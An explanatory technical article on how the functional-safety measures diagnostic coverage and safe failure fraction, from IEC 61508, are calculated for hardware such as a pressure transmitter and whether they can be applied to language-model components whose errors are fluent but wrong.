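# Diagnostic coverage and safe failure fraction applied to language-model components

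## What diagnostic coverage and safe failure fraction measure, and what a semantic error is

Engineers use diagnostic coverage and safe failure fraction to rate the parts of a protective system. Diagnostic coverage is the share of a component's dangerous failures that its built-in tests catch. Safe failure fraction is the share of all its failures that are either safe or caught by those tests. Both measures belong to functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with equipment that has to work correctly for people to be safe. Both are terms in IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's (IEC) general standard for safety systems with electrical, electronic or programmable parts. The published edition dates from 2010. Voting on a new edition of Part 2, which adds requirements on diagnostic functions, closes on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026).

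Diagnostic coverage and safe failure fraction describe hardware such as sensors, relays and circuit boards. A language model typically fails differently, by producing a fluent but wrong answer. Applying the figures to it requires defining what counts as a failure and what counts as detecting one.

### A system that must act on demand

IEC (2022) illustrates the standard with a pressure vessel whose valve should open within 2 seconds when the pressure rises to 2.6 bar, to keep the vessel from rupturing. Opening the valve is a safety function, an action that brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, to protect against a specific hazard. The safe state here is a vessel with its valve open. A sensor, a small computer and the valve carry out the function together. Their failures are hard to notice because they may not need to act for months, and a valve that has rusted shut looks like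 a working one until the pressure rises.

A safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade from 1 to 4 for how dependable a safety function must be, with 4 the highest. IEC gives the valve SIL 2 with a risk reduction of 150, so the function is allowed to fail on roughly one demand in 150. The standard also caps the SIL a designer may claim, based on the component's safe failure fraction and the design's redundancy.

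*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) defines failure in this field as the end of a unit's ability to provide a required function, or its operation in any way other than as required. Under this definition, a component that keeps running but does the wrong thing has failed.

A dangerous failure, such as the stuck valve, can lead to the harm that the system exists to prevent. The standard, as reproduced in Schneider Electric's *Functional Safety Terminology*, defines a safe failure as one that causes the safety function to operate spuriously or makes that more likely. For example, the valve opens at normal pressure and production stops, but nobody is hurt. Rausand's lecture slides, *Reliability of Safety Systems*, define a safe failure more broadly as any failure without dangerous potential. The difference affects the arithmetic because a burnt-out indicator lamp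 is a safe failure under Rausand's definition but not under the standard's.

Dangerous failures are further divided into detected and undetected, depending on whether a diagnostic (an automatic test that runs while the system is in service) reports them. Rausand describes two main diagnostic techniques. One compares a circuit's voltage, timing or temperature with known characteristics, and the other compares data from two or more units that ought to agree. Neither technique catches every failure. The encyclopaedia of the ILO, the United Nations' labour agency, describes a controller whose self-checking diagnostic triggers a secondary switch-off. This design might tolerate certain failures of its output card but not a failure of its input card.

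Technicians also carry out proof tests, which are periodic inspections for faults the diagnostics have missed. Diagnostic coverage doesn't count faults found by these tests as detected, so a fault found only at the yearly inspection is still classed as an undetected failure.

### The two formulas

The symbol λ stands for a failure rate, usually in failures per hour. With λS for safe failures, λDD for dangerous detected and λDU for dangerous undetected failures, diagnostic coverage (DC) is the rate of dangerous detected failures divided by the rate of all dangerous failures:

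DC = λDD / (λDD + λDU)

Safe failure fraction (SFF) is the rate of safe and dangerous detected failures together, divided by the rate of all failures:

SFF = (λS + λDD) / (λS + λDD + λDU)

Suppose a component has 100 failures, of which 50 are safe, 40 are dangerous but detected, and 10 are dangerous and undetected. Its diagnostic coverage is 40/50, or 80%, and its safe failure fraction is 90/100, or 90%. If a redesign adds 100 spurious shutdowns, which count as safe failures, and changes nothing else, coverage stays at 80% but the safe failure fraction rises to 190/200, or 95%, even though the component is as dangerous as before.

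Diagnostic coverage and safe failure fraction are both shares of failures, so neither measures how often the component fails. A second component that fails ten times as often, with the same proportion of each failure type, also has 80% diagnostic coverage and a 90% safe failure fraction, but it has ten times as many dangerous undetected failures.

### Random and systematic failures

The standard also sorts failures by cause. A random hardware failure comes from physical degradation, such as ageing or stress. Engineers can't predict when a particular resistor will fail, but they can measure the rate at which a large number of them fail. A systematic failure has a fixed cause in the specification, design, manufacture or operating procedures, and only changing one of these removes it. If a programmer types 26 bar instead of 2.6, every copy of the controller fails in the same way at the same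 pressure, however new its circuits are.

Systematic failures make up a substantial share of failures. IEC cites a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems. Faulty specification was the primary cause in 44% of them, and more than 60% of the failures were already in the systems before they entered service. The sample is small, but the findings help explain why the standard devotes so much of its text to specification and design.

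Both measures, however, concern hardware failures. The IEC data dictionary entry *safe failure fraction* (2016) defines it as a "fraction of the overall random hardware failure rate of a device". Schneider Electric's *diagnostic coverage* gives the IEC 61508 definition, which refers to dangerous hardware failures and automatic diagnostic tests. A language model's wrong answers do not come from wear, and engineers disagree about whether software has a failure rate.

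### The language-model component

A language-model component is a language model that a larger program calls to do part of a job, such as pulling fields out of a document or sorting messages. In the simplest arrangement, the program sends text and the model returns text. In an agent, the model also calls tools (a search, a database query, a payment service) and works through many steps, each building on earlier results.

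Some failures of a language-model component are obvious. The service crashes, the call times out, or the model returns broken JSON (a common text format for data) that the receiving program cannot read. In reliability engineering, a failure that is evident to staff as soon as it occurs is called an immediately revealed failure. IADC's *Random Failure*, a page in the drilling industry's lexicon, takes this term from an ISO technical report.

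Other failures leave no such trace. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey of how companies host these models, contrasts crashes and timeouts with invented facts returned under HTTP status 200, the web's code for success. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, calls agents "fail-plausible" when they turn an internal error into coherent but false output. Here, a semantic error is any output that is well formed and raises no alarm but is wrong for the task.

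Suppose an invoice has a subtotal of 1,200.00, tax of 240.00 and a total of 1,440.00. A program uses a model to extract the total, and the model returns 1,200.00. The field has the right name and the value is a number with two decimals, so the program continues as usual. This semantic error may also be a dangerous failure, depending on the application. It may well be dangerous if the program pays the supplier that sum, but not if a clerk only wants the invoices in rough order of size. If the model had returned no figure and the invoice had gone to a clerk instead, that would be a safe failure wherever the delay does no harm.

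Semantic errors remain common where format errors have become rare. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, which specifies the fields and types the answer must have. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, complied with the schema on 99.3% of records and returned exactly the right value for 79.8% of fields, in scores that give complex schemas more weight. The scoring of values is strict, so "United States" earns nothing where the answer key has "American", and neither do correct items in the wrong order. The researchers, whose company has its own model in the ranking, also ran the models with reasoning off or at its minimum. Even so, a test that checks only format can't detect most of the mismatches behind that gap of almost 20 points.

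The balance between the two sorts of failure depends on the model and the task. In *VAREX* (2026), another extraction benchmark, models with fewer than four billion parameters failed mostly on format, for instance by returning the schema instead of an answer. Between two and four billion parameters, the failures shifted to misread characters, invented values and missed fields. Larger models still fail on format when the schema is big enough. In *ExtractBench* (2026), no frontier model produced valid output for a financial schema of 369 fields. In one domain of the same benchmark, however, models produced valid output 90% of the time but had a pass rate of only 12.5%.

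Coverage can therefore fall when a model improves. For example, a small model might get 100 outputs in a thousand wrong, 60 of them malformed, while a better model gets 20 wrong, 2 of them malformed. If the only test is whether the output parses, and every one of these failures is dangerous when unnoticed, switching to the better model lowers coverage from 60% to 10%, even though it also reduces the number of undetected errors from 40 to 18.

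### Why detection needs a reference

A parser needs only the output, but a test that catches the wrong invoice total has to compare it with something else. A checker, the counterpart of a hardware diagnostic, is an automatic test, rule or model that flags wrong outputs during operation. *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* (2025) describes three kinds of check: the output must parse under the schema, the extracted values must occur in the source text, and the amounts must agree arithmetically. The wrong total, 1,200.00, passes the first check, and it passes the second because the number appears on the page as the subtotal. It fails the third if the model extracted the subtotal and the tax correctly. If the model had copied all three amounts from an older invoice reprinted on page two, they would pass every check.

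The fault can also lie upstream, in what a tool returned. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, studied agents that ask a catalogue service how many records meet certain conditions. When the service's documentation misnames a filter, the service ignores that filter, reports success and returns a count that is too high. Inspecting that response alone cannot reveal the fault. They therefore send further queries to check that the number of records that meet a condition plus the number that do not equals the number without the condition. With injected faults and no guard, seven open models gave wrong answers in 74.0% of runs. Adding a language-model judge that could block suspect results lowered this only to 70.8%, but giving the same judge the results of the extra queries lowered it to 6.1%.

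A checker can use the counting rule to show that a number is wrong without knowing the right one. But its alarms aren't enough to estimate its coverage, because some faults leave the sums consistent and so raise no alarm (Dip and colleagues built two such faults into their benchmark). The estimate needs a reference, meaning whatever is used to decide whether an output was wrong. One way to obtain a reference is an audit (the counterpart of the proof test), a slower and more thorough examination of a sample of outputs, including outputs that no checker flagged.

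The reference for the valve is its specification of 2.6 bar and 2 seconds. For AI systems, Egawa and Mariani list the definition of a "correct" output among the topics still to settle. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) uses the term "oracle" for the procedure that decides whether a failure occurred. Zhao distinguishes the failure from the oracle's judgement because an oracle can miss failures or classify acceptable answers as failures.

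Good reference answers take work to produce. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), whose benchmark *ExtractBench* is separate from the earlier one of the same name, did not use a single extractor's output as the answer key, because the key would repeat that extractor's mistakes and favour it in the scores. For real documents, they ran systems from different model families, accepted the values on which all agreed and had a reviewer settle the rest by checking the page. For long synthetic lists, they fixed the values before generating the document, and for scanned forms, a person checked every field. Only the synthetic lists have answers that are exact by construction. Agreement between systems is weaker evidence because, as Zhao notes about judges, agreement alone cannot reveal a bias that they share.

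Human review leaves errors too. Singh and colleagues estimated from samples that about 3% of their text records were still wrong after review by people and a model, and they corrected the errors they found. A reference with that error rate would be too inaccurate to measure a component that is wrong in 1% of its outputs, because the reference's error rate would be about three times the component's.

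Readers of a coverage figure for a language model should therefore check its denominator. Coverage is the number of detected dangerous failures divided by the number of all dangerous failures, including those that no checker flagged, so a log of confirmed alarms supplies only the numerator. The figure also depends on what counts as one failure. If an agent makes a wrong lookup at step 3 and carries the result through ten further steps, that could be counted as one failure or eleven.

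Who decided which outputs were wrong, and on what evidence, matters just as much. If the reference misses the same errors as the checker, the denominator excludes those errors and the estimated coverage is too high.

A failure counts as detected only if it is detected by the deadline, the latest moment at which detection still prevents the harm. In hardware, the counterpart of this deadline is the process safety time. Detection latency is the time, or the number of agent steps, from the production of an error to its detection. If a checker flags a wrong invoice total before the bank transfer and the program holds the payment, the failure counts as detected. If the flag comes at the end of the month, the supplier already has the wrong sum, and the failure should be counted as undetected.

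## A pressure transmitter: how the figures are calculated and used

A pressure transmitter measures the pressure in a vessel or pipe and sends the reading to a controller as an electrical signal. It could serve as the sensor in IEC's example, where a valve has to open at 2.6 bar. Suppose a transmitter has 1,000 failures per billion hours of operation, 400 of them safe and 600 dangerous, and its diagnostics catch 80% of the dangerous ones. At that total rate, a transmitter fails once every 114 years on average, which is too rarely for anyone to get these figures by watching a few transmitters on a bench, so engineers calculate them from the parts inside.

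### Sorting the failures of each part

The usual method is a failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA). An analyst goes through the circuit part by part and lists the ways each part can fail. A resistor can break or drift, for example, and a memory cell can flip. The worksheet Rausand shows has columns for the effect of each failure mode, its rate, and whether a diagnostic can detect it. The last columns divide the rate among safe, dangerous detected and dangerous undetected failures.

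O'Reilly's *Assessing Safe Failure Fraction and Diagnostic Coverage*, an extract from a safety handbook, gives such a table for a single failure mode, an output that fails low. To find the dangerous failure rate, the analyst multiplies a component's total failure rate by the percentage of its failures that drive the output low. If a chip has 50 failures per billion hours and 20% of them drive the output low, its dangerous failure rate is 10 per billion hours. A diagnostic with 90% coverage detects 9 of these and leaves 1 undetected.

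Whether a failure mode is dangerous depends on what the transmitter is for. A reading that jumps to 3 bar opens the vessel's valve unnecessarily, which is a safe failure. If the transmitter instead had to stop a pump when the pressure fell too low, the same jump would be dangerous because it would hide the fall. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2009) therefore warn analysts to check the context behind any failure data they reuse. Their handbook, *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, describes the PDS method, which the Norwegian petroleum industry uses widely.

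For the transmitter, the analysis might end in the totals below, in failures per billion hours. The split between the three blocks is invented.

| Block | Safe | Dangerous | Coverage | Dangerous detected | Dangerous undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing cell and input circuit | 100 | 200 | 60% | 120 | 80 |
| Processor and memory | 200 | 300 | 90% | 270 | 30 |
| Output circuit | 100 | 100 | 90% | 90 | 10 |
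| Whole transmitter | 400 | 600 | 80% | 480 | 120 |

The sensing block has a third of the dangerous failures but two thirds of the undetected ones, so a better diagnostic there would help most.

Analysts fill in the coverage column using tables in Part 2 of the standard. These list diagnostic techniques for each kind of part, such as memory, clocks, power supplies and sensors, and rate each technique low, medium or high, which correspond to coverage of at most 60%, 90% and 99%. A coverage figure for hardware can therefore start as a judgement about a type of test, before anyone has counted what the test catches in a particular device. That judgement can be too generous. Hauge and colleagues report that manufacturers' analyses often give failure rates a tenth or less of those seen in operation, and they name optimistic coverage as one cause.

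An FMEDA requires a list of the ways each part can fail, a rate for each, and a specification of the correct output. For a transmitter, the specification is simple because the reading should match the pressure. The analysis can be done without a log of real failures of the finished device.

### From failure rates to the probability of failure on demand

The safe failure fraction of this transmitter is (400 + 480) / 1,000, or 88%. Its safety depends mostly on the remaining 120 failures, which go undetected until a proof test or a real rise in pressure reveals them.

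Suppose technicians carry out a proof test once a year, or every 8,760 hours. Out of a thousand such transmitters, about one develops an undetected dangerous failure in that time. The failure can occur at any point in the year, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. Multiplying the rate by half the interval gives the average probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the transmitter is already in a failed state when the pressure rises. With T for the proof-test interval:

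PFD = λDU × T / 2 = 120 × 10⁻⁹ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 5.3 × 10⁻⁴

That is about one demand in 1,900. For safety functions that act less often than about once a year, the standard gives each SIL a band of PFD values. SIL 1 runs from 10⁻² to 10⁻¹, SIL 2 from 10⁻³ to 10⁻², SIL 3 from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ and SIL 4 from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴. The transmitter's figure is in the SIL 3 band.

However, the bands apply to the whole safety function, so the transmitter shares the allowance with the controller and the valve. IEC's vessel needs a risk reduction of 150, which allows a PFD of about 6.7 × 10⁻³. The transmitter would use 8% of that.

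The short formula also ignores repair time. The 61508 Association's *Reliability*, guidance from an industry group, adds a term for it, which is the rate of all dangerous failures multiplied by the mean time to restore the device. If the mean time is 8 hours, the term is 4.8 × 10⁻⁶, less than 1% of the total.

A proof test that misses some failures matters far more. As Hauge and colleagues describe, technicians may test a pressure transmitter by applying pressure directly to its diaphragm instead of raising the pressure in the vessel. The transmitter then passes even if the line connecting it to the vessel is plugged. Suppose the yearly test reveals 90% of the 120 undetected failures and the other 12 remain until the transmitter is replaced after 15 years. The Association's formula for these residual failures has the same form, with 15 years in place of the test interval. The total PFD becomes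 1.3 × 10⁻³, which is in the SIL 2 band, and more than half of it comes from the 12 failures the test misses.

Even with a perfect proof test, the probability of failure rises over the year from zero to about 1.05 × 10⁻³ just before the next test, which is slightly outside the SIL 3 band. Hauge and colleagues point out that an average can meet a target even when the peak exceeds it.

IEC 61508 does not require systematic failures to be quantified, so none of these figures includes them. The PDS method includes them where possible, on the grounds that they can dominate the total. It also counts failures as detected if staff happen to notice them between tests, whereas diagnostic coverage in IEC 61508 counts only those detected by automatic tests. Two analysts using the same records for the same transmitter could therefore report different coverage.

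### The cap on the claimed level

To claim SIL 3, a design needs a PFD in the SIL 3 band and must also satisfy the architectural constraints, the standard's rules on how much redundancy a given SIL requires. The lower of the two results sets the level, which Lundteigen and Rausand call the weakest-link principle in *Extension to Chapter 2. Architectural Constraints*.

The 2010 edition offers two ways to apply the constraints. One of them, Route 1H, uses the safe failure fraction and the hardware fault tolerance, which is the number of dangerous failures a subsystem can have and still perform its function. A single transmitter has a fault tolerance of 0, and a pair in which either transmitter can open the valve has a fault tolerance of 1.

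Route 1H also separates simple elements from complex ones. A Type A element has well-defined failure modes, fully predictable behaviour under fault, and enough dependable data to support its claimed failure rates. An element that misses any of these conditions is Type B. In practice, devices with microprocessors are Type B, as exida's *Back to Basics 15 Architectural Constraints* explains, and the transmitter has one. The highest SIL that Route 1H permits for Type B elements is as follows:

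| Safe failure fraction | Fault tolerance 0 | Fault tolerance 1 | Fault tolerance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | None | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

With a safe failure fraction of 88%, a single transmitter can support only a SIL 1 claim, two levels below the band its PFD falls in. If it were Type A, the limit would be SIL 2.

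IEC's vessel needs SIL 2, so a designer following Route 1H would have to fit a second transmitter. The second one lowers the PFD, but causes that disable both at once limit the reduction. If 5% of the undetected failures have a shared cause, the 61508 Association's formula for a pair tested at the same time gives a PFD of about 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, roughly a twentieth of the figure for one transmitter. Almost all of that comes from the shared failures. If the two transmitters failed independently, the PFD would be about 4 × 10⁻⁷.

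The designer could instead buy a transmitter with a safe failure fraction of 90%, which can save money by reducing the number of transmitters needed. exida's *The Architectural Constraint Blind Side* describes a SIL 2 sensor group in which two devices must agree before the system trips. The group would need four generic transmitters, perhaps three certified ones with diagnostics, or as few as two with a safe failure fraction between 90% and 99%.

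Route 2H sets the redundancy for each SIL without using the safe failure fraction, but it requires extensive field data on the element and a stated level of confidence in the failure rates, which exida's *What Architectural Constraints Does My Device Meet, and What Does it Mean?* (2016) gives as 90%. In low-demand use, Route 2H permits SIL 2 without redundancy, so the transmitter could be used alone on the vessel if its field records were good enough. A newly designed transmitter has no such records. Analog Devices' *I Think I Might Be Losing My Faith in SFF*, a chipmaker's blog post, raises this problem for new electronic modules in general, and adds that the redundancy Route 2H requires is awkward in robots, where space and weight are limited.

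### Detection has to come in time

The safe failure fraction counts a dangerous detected failure as safe. *Assessment of Hardware Safety Integrity Requirements* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2006) explains that this assumes somebody repairs the fault at once and other measures maintain protection in the meantime. A diagnostic that only raises an alarm, rather than shutting the plant down, depends on an operator to respond.

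Where demands are rare, detection latency affects the PFD through the restoration time, which the standard calculates by adding the interval between diagnostic tests to the repair time. With an 8-hour repair and diagnostics that run almost continuously, the transmitter's 480 detected failures contribute 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ to the PFD. If the diagnostics ran every two months, the same failures would contribute 7.0 × 10⁻⁴, more than the undetected failures do. The safe failure fraction would be 88% in both cases because its formula does not include time.

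A manufacturer could therefore raise the safe failure fraction by calling an infrequent test a diagnostic. Lundteigen and Rausand found the standard vague about the difference between diagnostics and proof tests. Their example is a partial stroke test, which moves a valve part of the way to show that it isn't stuck. They ask whether an analyst should classify the test differently if it runs every week rather than every two months.

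The rules are stricter for functions that act more often than about once a year or work continuously. In these functions, diagnostics on an element without redundancy are credited only if the interval between diagnostic tests plus the time needed to reach the safe state is shorter than the process safety time. This is the period between a failure that could cause the harm and the last moment at which action can prevent it. If the function acts on demand, the standard also accepts diagnostic tests that run at least 100 times as often as demands occur.

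Suppose a fault in the transmitter could let the vessel rupture within 10 seconds. A diagnostic that runs every 5 seconds, followed by a valve that opens in 2, takes at most 7 seconds, so it can be credited. An hourly memory test is too slow for that, but it can still qualify under the alternative if demands come once a week, because it then runs 168 times per demand. A fault that appears at a random moment is present for half an hour on average before the next test, so the chance that a demand arrives first is about 0.3%.

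If demands come every day, the hourly test runs only 24 times per demand and no longer counts toward diagnostic coverage. If all 270 detected failures in the processor and memory block depend on that test, they now count as undetected. The transmitter's coverage then falls from 80% to 35%, and its safe failure fraction from 88% to 61%. The circuit is unchanged and the test still finds the same faults, but too late for this application.

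### The dispute over safe failure fraction

The main objection to safe failure fraction is that adding safe failures raises it, as the spurious shutdowns did in the earlier 100-failure example. If the transmitter had another 400 safe failures per billion hours, its safe failure fraction would rise to (800 + 480) / 1,400, or 91%, and Route 1H would then permit SIL 2 without a second transmitter. Undetected dangerous failures would remain at 120 per billion hours and the PFD at 5.3 × 10⁻⁴.

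Lundteigen and Rausand described this loophole in 2006. Under the first edition of the standard, the extra failures did not even have to cause needless trips, so a manufacturer could add a feature with no bearing on safety and count its faults as safe. The PDS method prevents this by leaving non-critical failures out of the calculation. Hauge and colleagues noted in 2009 that the committee draft of the second edition proposed much the same. The 2010 edition excludes failures that have no effect on the safety function and failures of parts that play no role in it. If the 400 extra failures were in the display, the transmitter's safe failure fraction would now stay at 88%.

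The exclusion does not cover spurious trips. If the 400 added failures open the valve needlessly, they still count as safe, and the safe failure fraction still rises to 91%. Adding a part whose dangerous failures are mostly detected can also raise it. The Analog Devices post describes a microcontroller whose memory suffers 1,000 random bit errors per billion hours, with a diagnostic that catches 99% of the dangerous ones. Such a memory can dominate the calculation so much that the element passes regardless of its other parts. Adding it to the original transmitter, and assuming that half its errors are safe, would bring the total to 2,000 failures, of which 125 are dangerous and undetected. The safe failure fraction would be about 94%, which would qualify the transmitter for a higher SIL even though it would be slightly more dangerous than before.

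In 2006, Lundteigen and Rausand suggested a replacement, the diagnostic failure fraction, which divides dangerous detected failures by all failures. For the original transmitter it is 48%, and adding 400 safe failures lowers it to 34%. They saw reason to penalise safe failures because needless trips wear out equipment, require restarts that can be hazardous, and lead staff to distrust alarms. The new fraction would not have fixed the memory problem, though, because it also rises with the rate of dangerous detected failures.

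Lundteigen and Rausand were later more critical, in *Architectural constraints in IEC 61508* (2009). They accepted that architectural constraints may be needed to compensate for systematic failures, but concluded that these constraints should not depend on the safe failure fraction, which they called "an unnecessary concept". Signoret and Leroy (2021), in *Functional Safety Related Modelling and Calculations*, also consider reliance on it questionable.

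Engineers who write the standards are divided as well. The Analog Devices post compares a device that has 50 dangerous failures per billion hours and no diagnostics with one that has 5,000 and a coverage of 99%. Both have 50 undetected dangerous failures per billion hours. If neither has any safe failures, Route 1H does not allow the first to be used as a single Type B element, but it allows the second to be used that way up to SIL 3. In an online poll on this choice, 58 people split evenly. Ten belonged to the responsible IEC working group, and seven of those ten preferred the device without diagnostics. The poll is too small to settle the question, but it suggests that the objection has support inside the committee.

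The argument for the constraints is that the calculated PFD can be unreliable. According to Lundteigen and Rausand's slides, the constraints exist to stop designers from justifying too simple an architecture with overly optimistic figures. The 61508 Association reports that failure rates for similar components often vary by up to a factor of 3 either side of the norm, depending on where the device is installed. Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French engineering reference, reports differences between databases of more than a factor of 10. If the transmitter's true failure rates were ten times the assumed ones, its PFD would be 5.3 × 10⁻³, and the SIL 3 claim would be wrong. Its safe failure fraction would still be 88%, so a cap based on it holds even when all the assumed failure rates are too low by the same factor.

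This is a good argument for having a cap, but a weaker one for tying it to the safe failure fraction. A fixed minimum of redundancy for each SIL, as in Route 2H, would be just as immune to errors in the failure rates. The safe failure fraction also offers little protection if the coverage figure is wrong. If the transmitter's diagnostics catch 60% of dangerous failures instead of 80%, the undetected failures double to 240 and the PFD also doubles, to just over the limit for SIL 3. The true safe failure fraction is then 76%, but an analyst who assumes 80% coverage will still report 88%. If the reported fraction is just above a threshold, this mistake lets the device claim a higher SIL than the cap should allow. With the 400 extra safe failures, the analyst would report 91%, enough for SIL 2, while the true figure would be 83%, enough only for SIL 1.

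Despite these objections, *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a university course text, still has worked examples for Route 1H, and the draft third edition of Part 2 keeps the safe failure fraction calculation.

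## The standards on AI: whether a language model has a failure rate at all

The transmitter's coverage and safe failure fraction came from failure rates for its resistors, memory cells and other parts. A language model has no parts that age, so an engineer needs another basis for calculating these figures for it. Standards bodies have begun to address AI in safety functions, but so far they have mostly classified it rather than given rules for rating it.

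The main document among the standards on AI is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report known by its number, TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). As a technical report, TR 5469 provides information but sets no requirements. When it appeared, mature functional safety standards did not cover AI, and some explicitly forbade its use.

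### Technology classes and usage levels

TR 5469 classifies AI on two scales. The technology class describes how far known methods can show that the technology is safe enough:

- Class I: engineers can develop and review it under the existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: the existing standards do only part of the job, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
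- Class III: the existing standards do not suffice, and no known methods fill the gap.

The usage level describes how closely the technology is tied to the safety function. The last column gives invented examples of a language model used at the plant with the pressure vessel.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automated decisions possible | The model reads alarm messages and decides whether to open the valve |
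| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | The model reads a transmitter's messages and reports a suspected blockage |
| B1 | A development tool, for a function that can decide automatically | The model writes code that opens the valve |
| B2 | A development tool, for a function that cannot | The model writes code for a display that advises operators |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | The model recommends process settings, which affect how often the pressure rises |
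| D | Outside the safety function, and unable to affect it | The model summarises shift notes on a separate computer |

Class I technology can follow the existing standards at every level. Class II technology needs additional requirements at levels A1 to C, and these vary with the level. TR 5469 provides no requirements for class III technology at those levels. At level D the class makes no difference, because the AI cannot influence the safety function. At levels A1 to C, the scheme also assumes that the AI has finished learning before it goes into service.

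A language model would fall into class II or class III. TR 5469 puts the C++ libraries that run a neural network in class I, because engineers can review them like other software, but describes class II or III as more likely for the deep learning model itself. It also distinguishes functions with a known scientific relationship between input and output, where engineers can show that a model is sufficiently complete, from functions without one, where this is hard to show. No known scientific relationship determines which words should follow an operator's report, so it would be hard to show that a language model is sufficiently complete for that task.

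The choice between the two classes depends on the task. For the invoice total, a developer can specify that the number returned must equal the total on the page, and a reviewer can check it. With a fixed model version and a large set of checked invoices, the developer can argue for class II. The right answer is much harder to specify for a model that reads free-text reports and judges whether a plant is safe. Without a specification there is little to verify, so that use looks like class III.

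### Backup, supervision and redundancy

TR 5469's chapter on control measures includes three ways to arrange a system around an AI component. In the backup pattern, a detector monitors the component, and the system switches to something else when the detector finds a problem. In the supervision pattern, a separate function keeps the system's behaviour within safe limits. In the redundancy pattern, several components do the same job, preferably in different ways.

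These patterns depend on diagnostic coverage to different degrees. A backup only helps with the errors its detector catches, so the detector's coverage limits the whole arrangement. A supervisor can reject an output without having the right answer. If a vessel's limit is 2.6 bar, the supervisor can reject a model's proposal of 4 bar, but it will accept 2.2 bar even when the right value was 1.8. Redundancy depends on whether the components make the same mistakes.

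A language model used as a checker may itself need a classification. TR 5469 gives AI in a diagnostic function as its example of level A2, and notes that the assessment can depend on whether the diagnostic is critical to safety or contributes little to it. A class III checker inside a safety system would therefore have the same problem as the model it checks.

### The third edition of IEC 61508

The third edition of IEC 61508 adopts these classes under the name "software technology classes", a term IEC added to the definitions in the 2025 draft of Part 4. The drafts of Parts 1 and 3 applied the classes differently.

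*Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the consultation page for Part 1 from the British standards body BSI, gives the proposed general scope. The standard would apply to class I software, and to class II software together with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on AI and functional safety. It would not apply to class III software. According to a note, the concept of a SIL can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class. Under this wording, a manufacturer could claim SIL 2 for a computer that runs a language model, but the claim would cover faults in the computer, not wrong answers from the model.

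IEC's 2025 draft of Part 3, which covers software, applies to all three classes, though it lists class I separately from classes II and III. It does not make TS 22440 a condition. A note on BSI's page for Part 3 only refers readers to TR 5469 and the TS 22440 series for further details. Read literally, Part 3 would cover the software that Part 1 leaves out.

This is more likely a drafting error than a policy. The committee had little reason to put the classes on separate lines if it wanted to treat them all alike. The cross-references to Part 4 don't match either. Part 1 cites definitions 3.2.15 to 3.2.17 and Part 3 cites 3.2.14 to 3.2.16, but in the contents list of the Part 4 draft, 3.2.17 is a term about checking the output of software tools. Part 3 is also meant to be used only with Parts 1 and 2, so a developer could hardly rely on its wider scope alone.

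The final drafts have not yet passed, so the 2010 edition remains in force. Voting on Parts 1, 2 and 3 closes on 13 November 2026. The new edition is due in early 2027, according to *What is IEC 61508?*, a page on the 61508 Association's website. IEC's summary of the final Part 1 lists a clarification on AI in the scope and otherwise refers to external guidance, while the summary for Part 3 lists no change concerning AI. Neither summary shows whether the two scopes now agree.

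Class II therefore depends heavily on TS 22440. The 2025 drafts cite TR 5469 as a 2024 document but give no publication year for TS 22440. Until TS 22440 is published, Part 1 gives developers a condition for class II software but not the means of meeting it.

The new edition seems likely to keep safe failure fraction, since the list of changes in the final draft of Part 2 does not include its removal. The mandatory annex in IEC's 2025 draft limits the calculation to "a hardware element", so the new edition does not support calculating a safe failure fraction for a language model.

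Clause 7.4.12 of Part 2 contains the new requirements on diagnostic functions and takes up about a page in the 2025 draft. The detailed requirements for software used in diagnostics move there from Part 3. The clause is therefore the natural place to look for rules on checkers, but a checker built on a language model would still have to be allowed under the scope restriction on its class.

Road vehicles have a separate AI specification, ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024. It builds on ISO 21448, a standard for the safety of the intended functionality, which covers performance limitations, where a system works as designed but still does the wrong thing. A camera that misses a pedestrian in low sun is an example, and a fluent wrong answer from an undamaged language model is arguably another.

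### The argument that model errors are systematic

Engineers who reject diagnostic coverage and safe failure fraction for language models can argue that a wrong answer fits the standard's definition of a systematic failure. If a model reads the subtotal as the total on one supplier's invoices, the developer has to change the prompt, the training or the surrounding program, because replacing the server will not correct the error.

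In practice, a language model also has no list of failure modes comparable to a resistor's, so an FMEDA like the transmitter's would have no rows to fill in. A failure rate measured on one company's invoices would not carry over to another's, whereas a resistor's failure rate roughly carries over between circuits.

IEC 61508 handles systematic failures by setting requirements for how people specify, design and test a system. The 2025 draft retains the position that the probability of such failures "cannot in general be quantified". Under the standard, a developer who meets all the requirements may treat the target for the safety function as achieved. The standard expresses confidence in the result as a systematic capability, a grade from 1 to 4 for how well the development process avoids and controls systematic faults.

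A language model's wrong answer isn't a random hardware failure just because the model chose its words at random. Models often do this, so the same invoice can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. The failure is unpredictable, but nothing has worn out, and the probability of a wrong answer on that invoice stays the same until somebody changes the model or its settings. If the program always picks the most probable word and the computation is repeatable, the answer is the same on every run.

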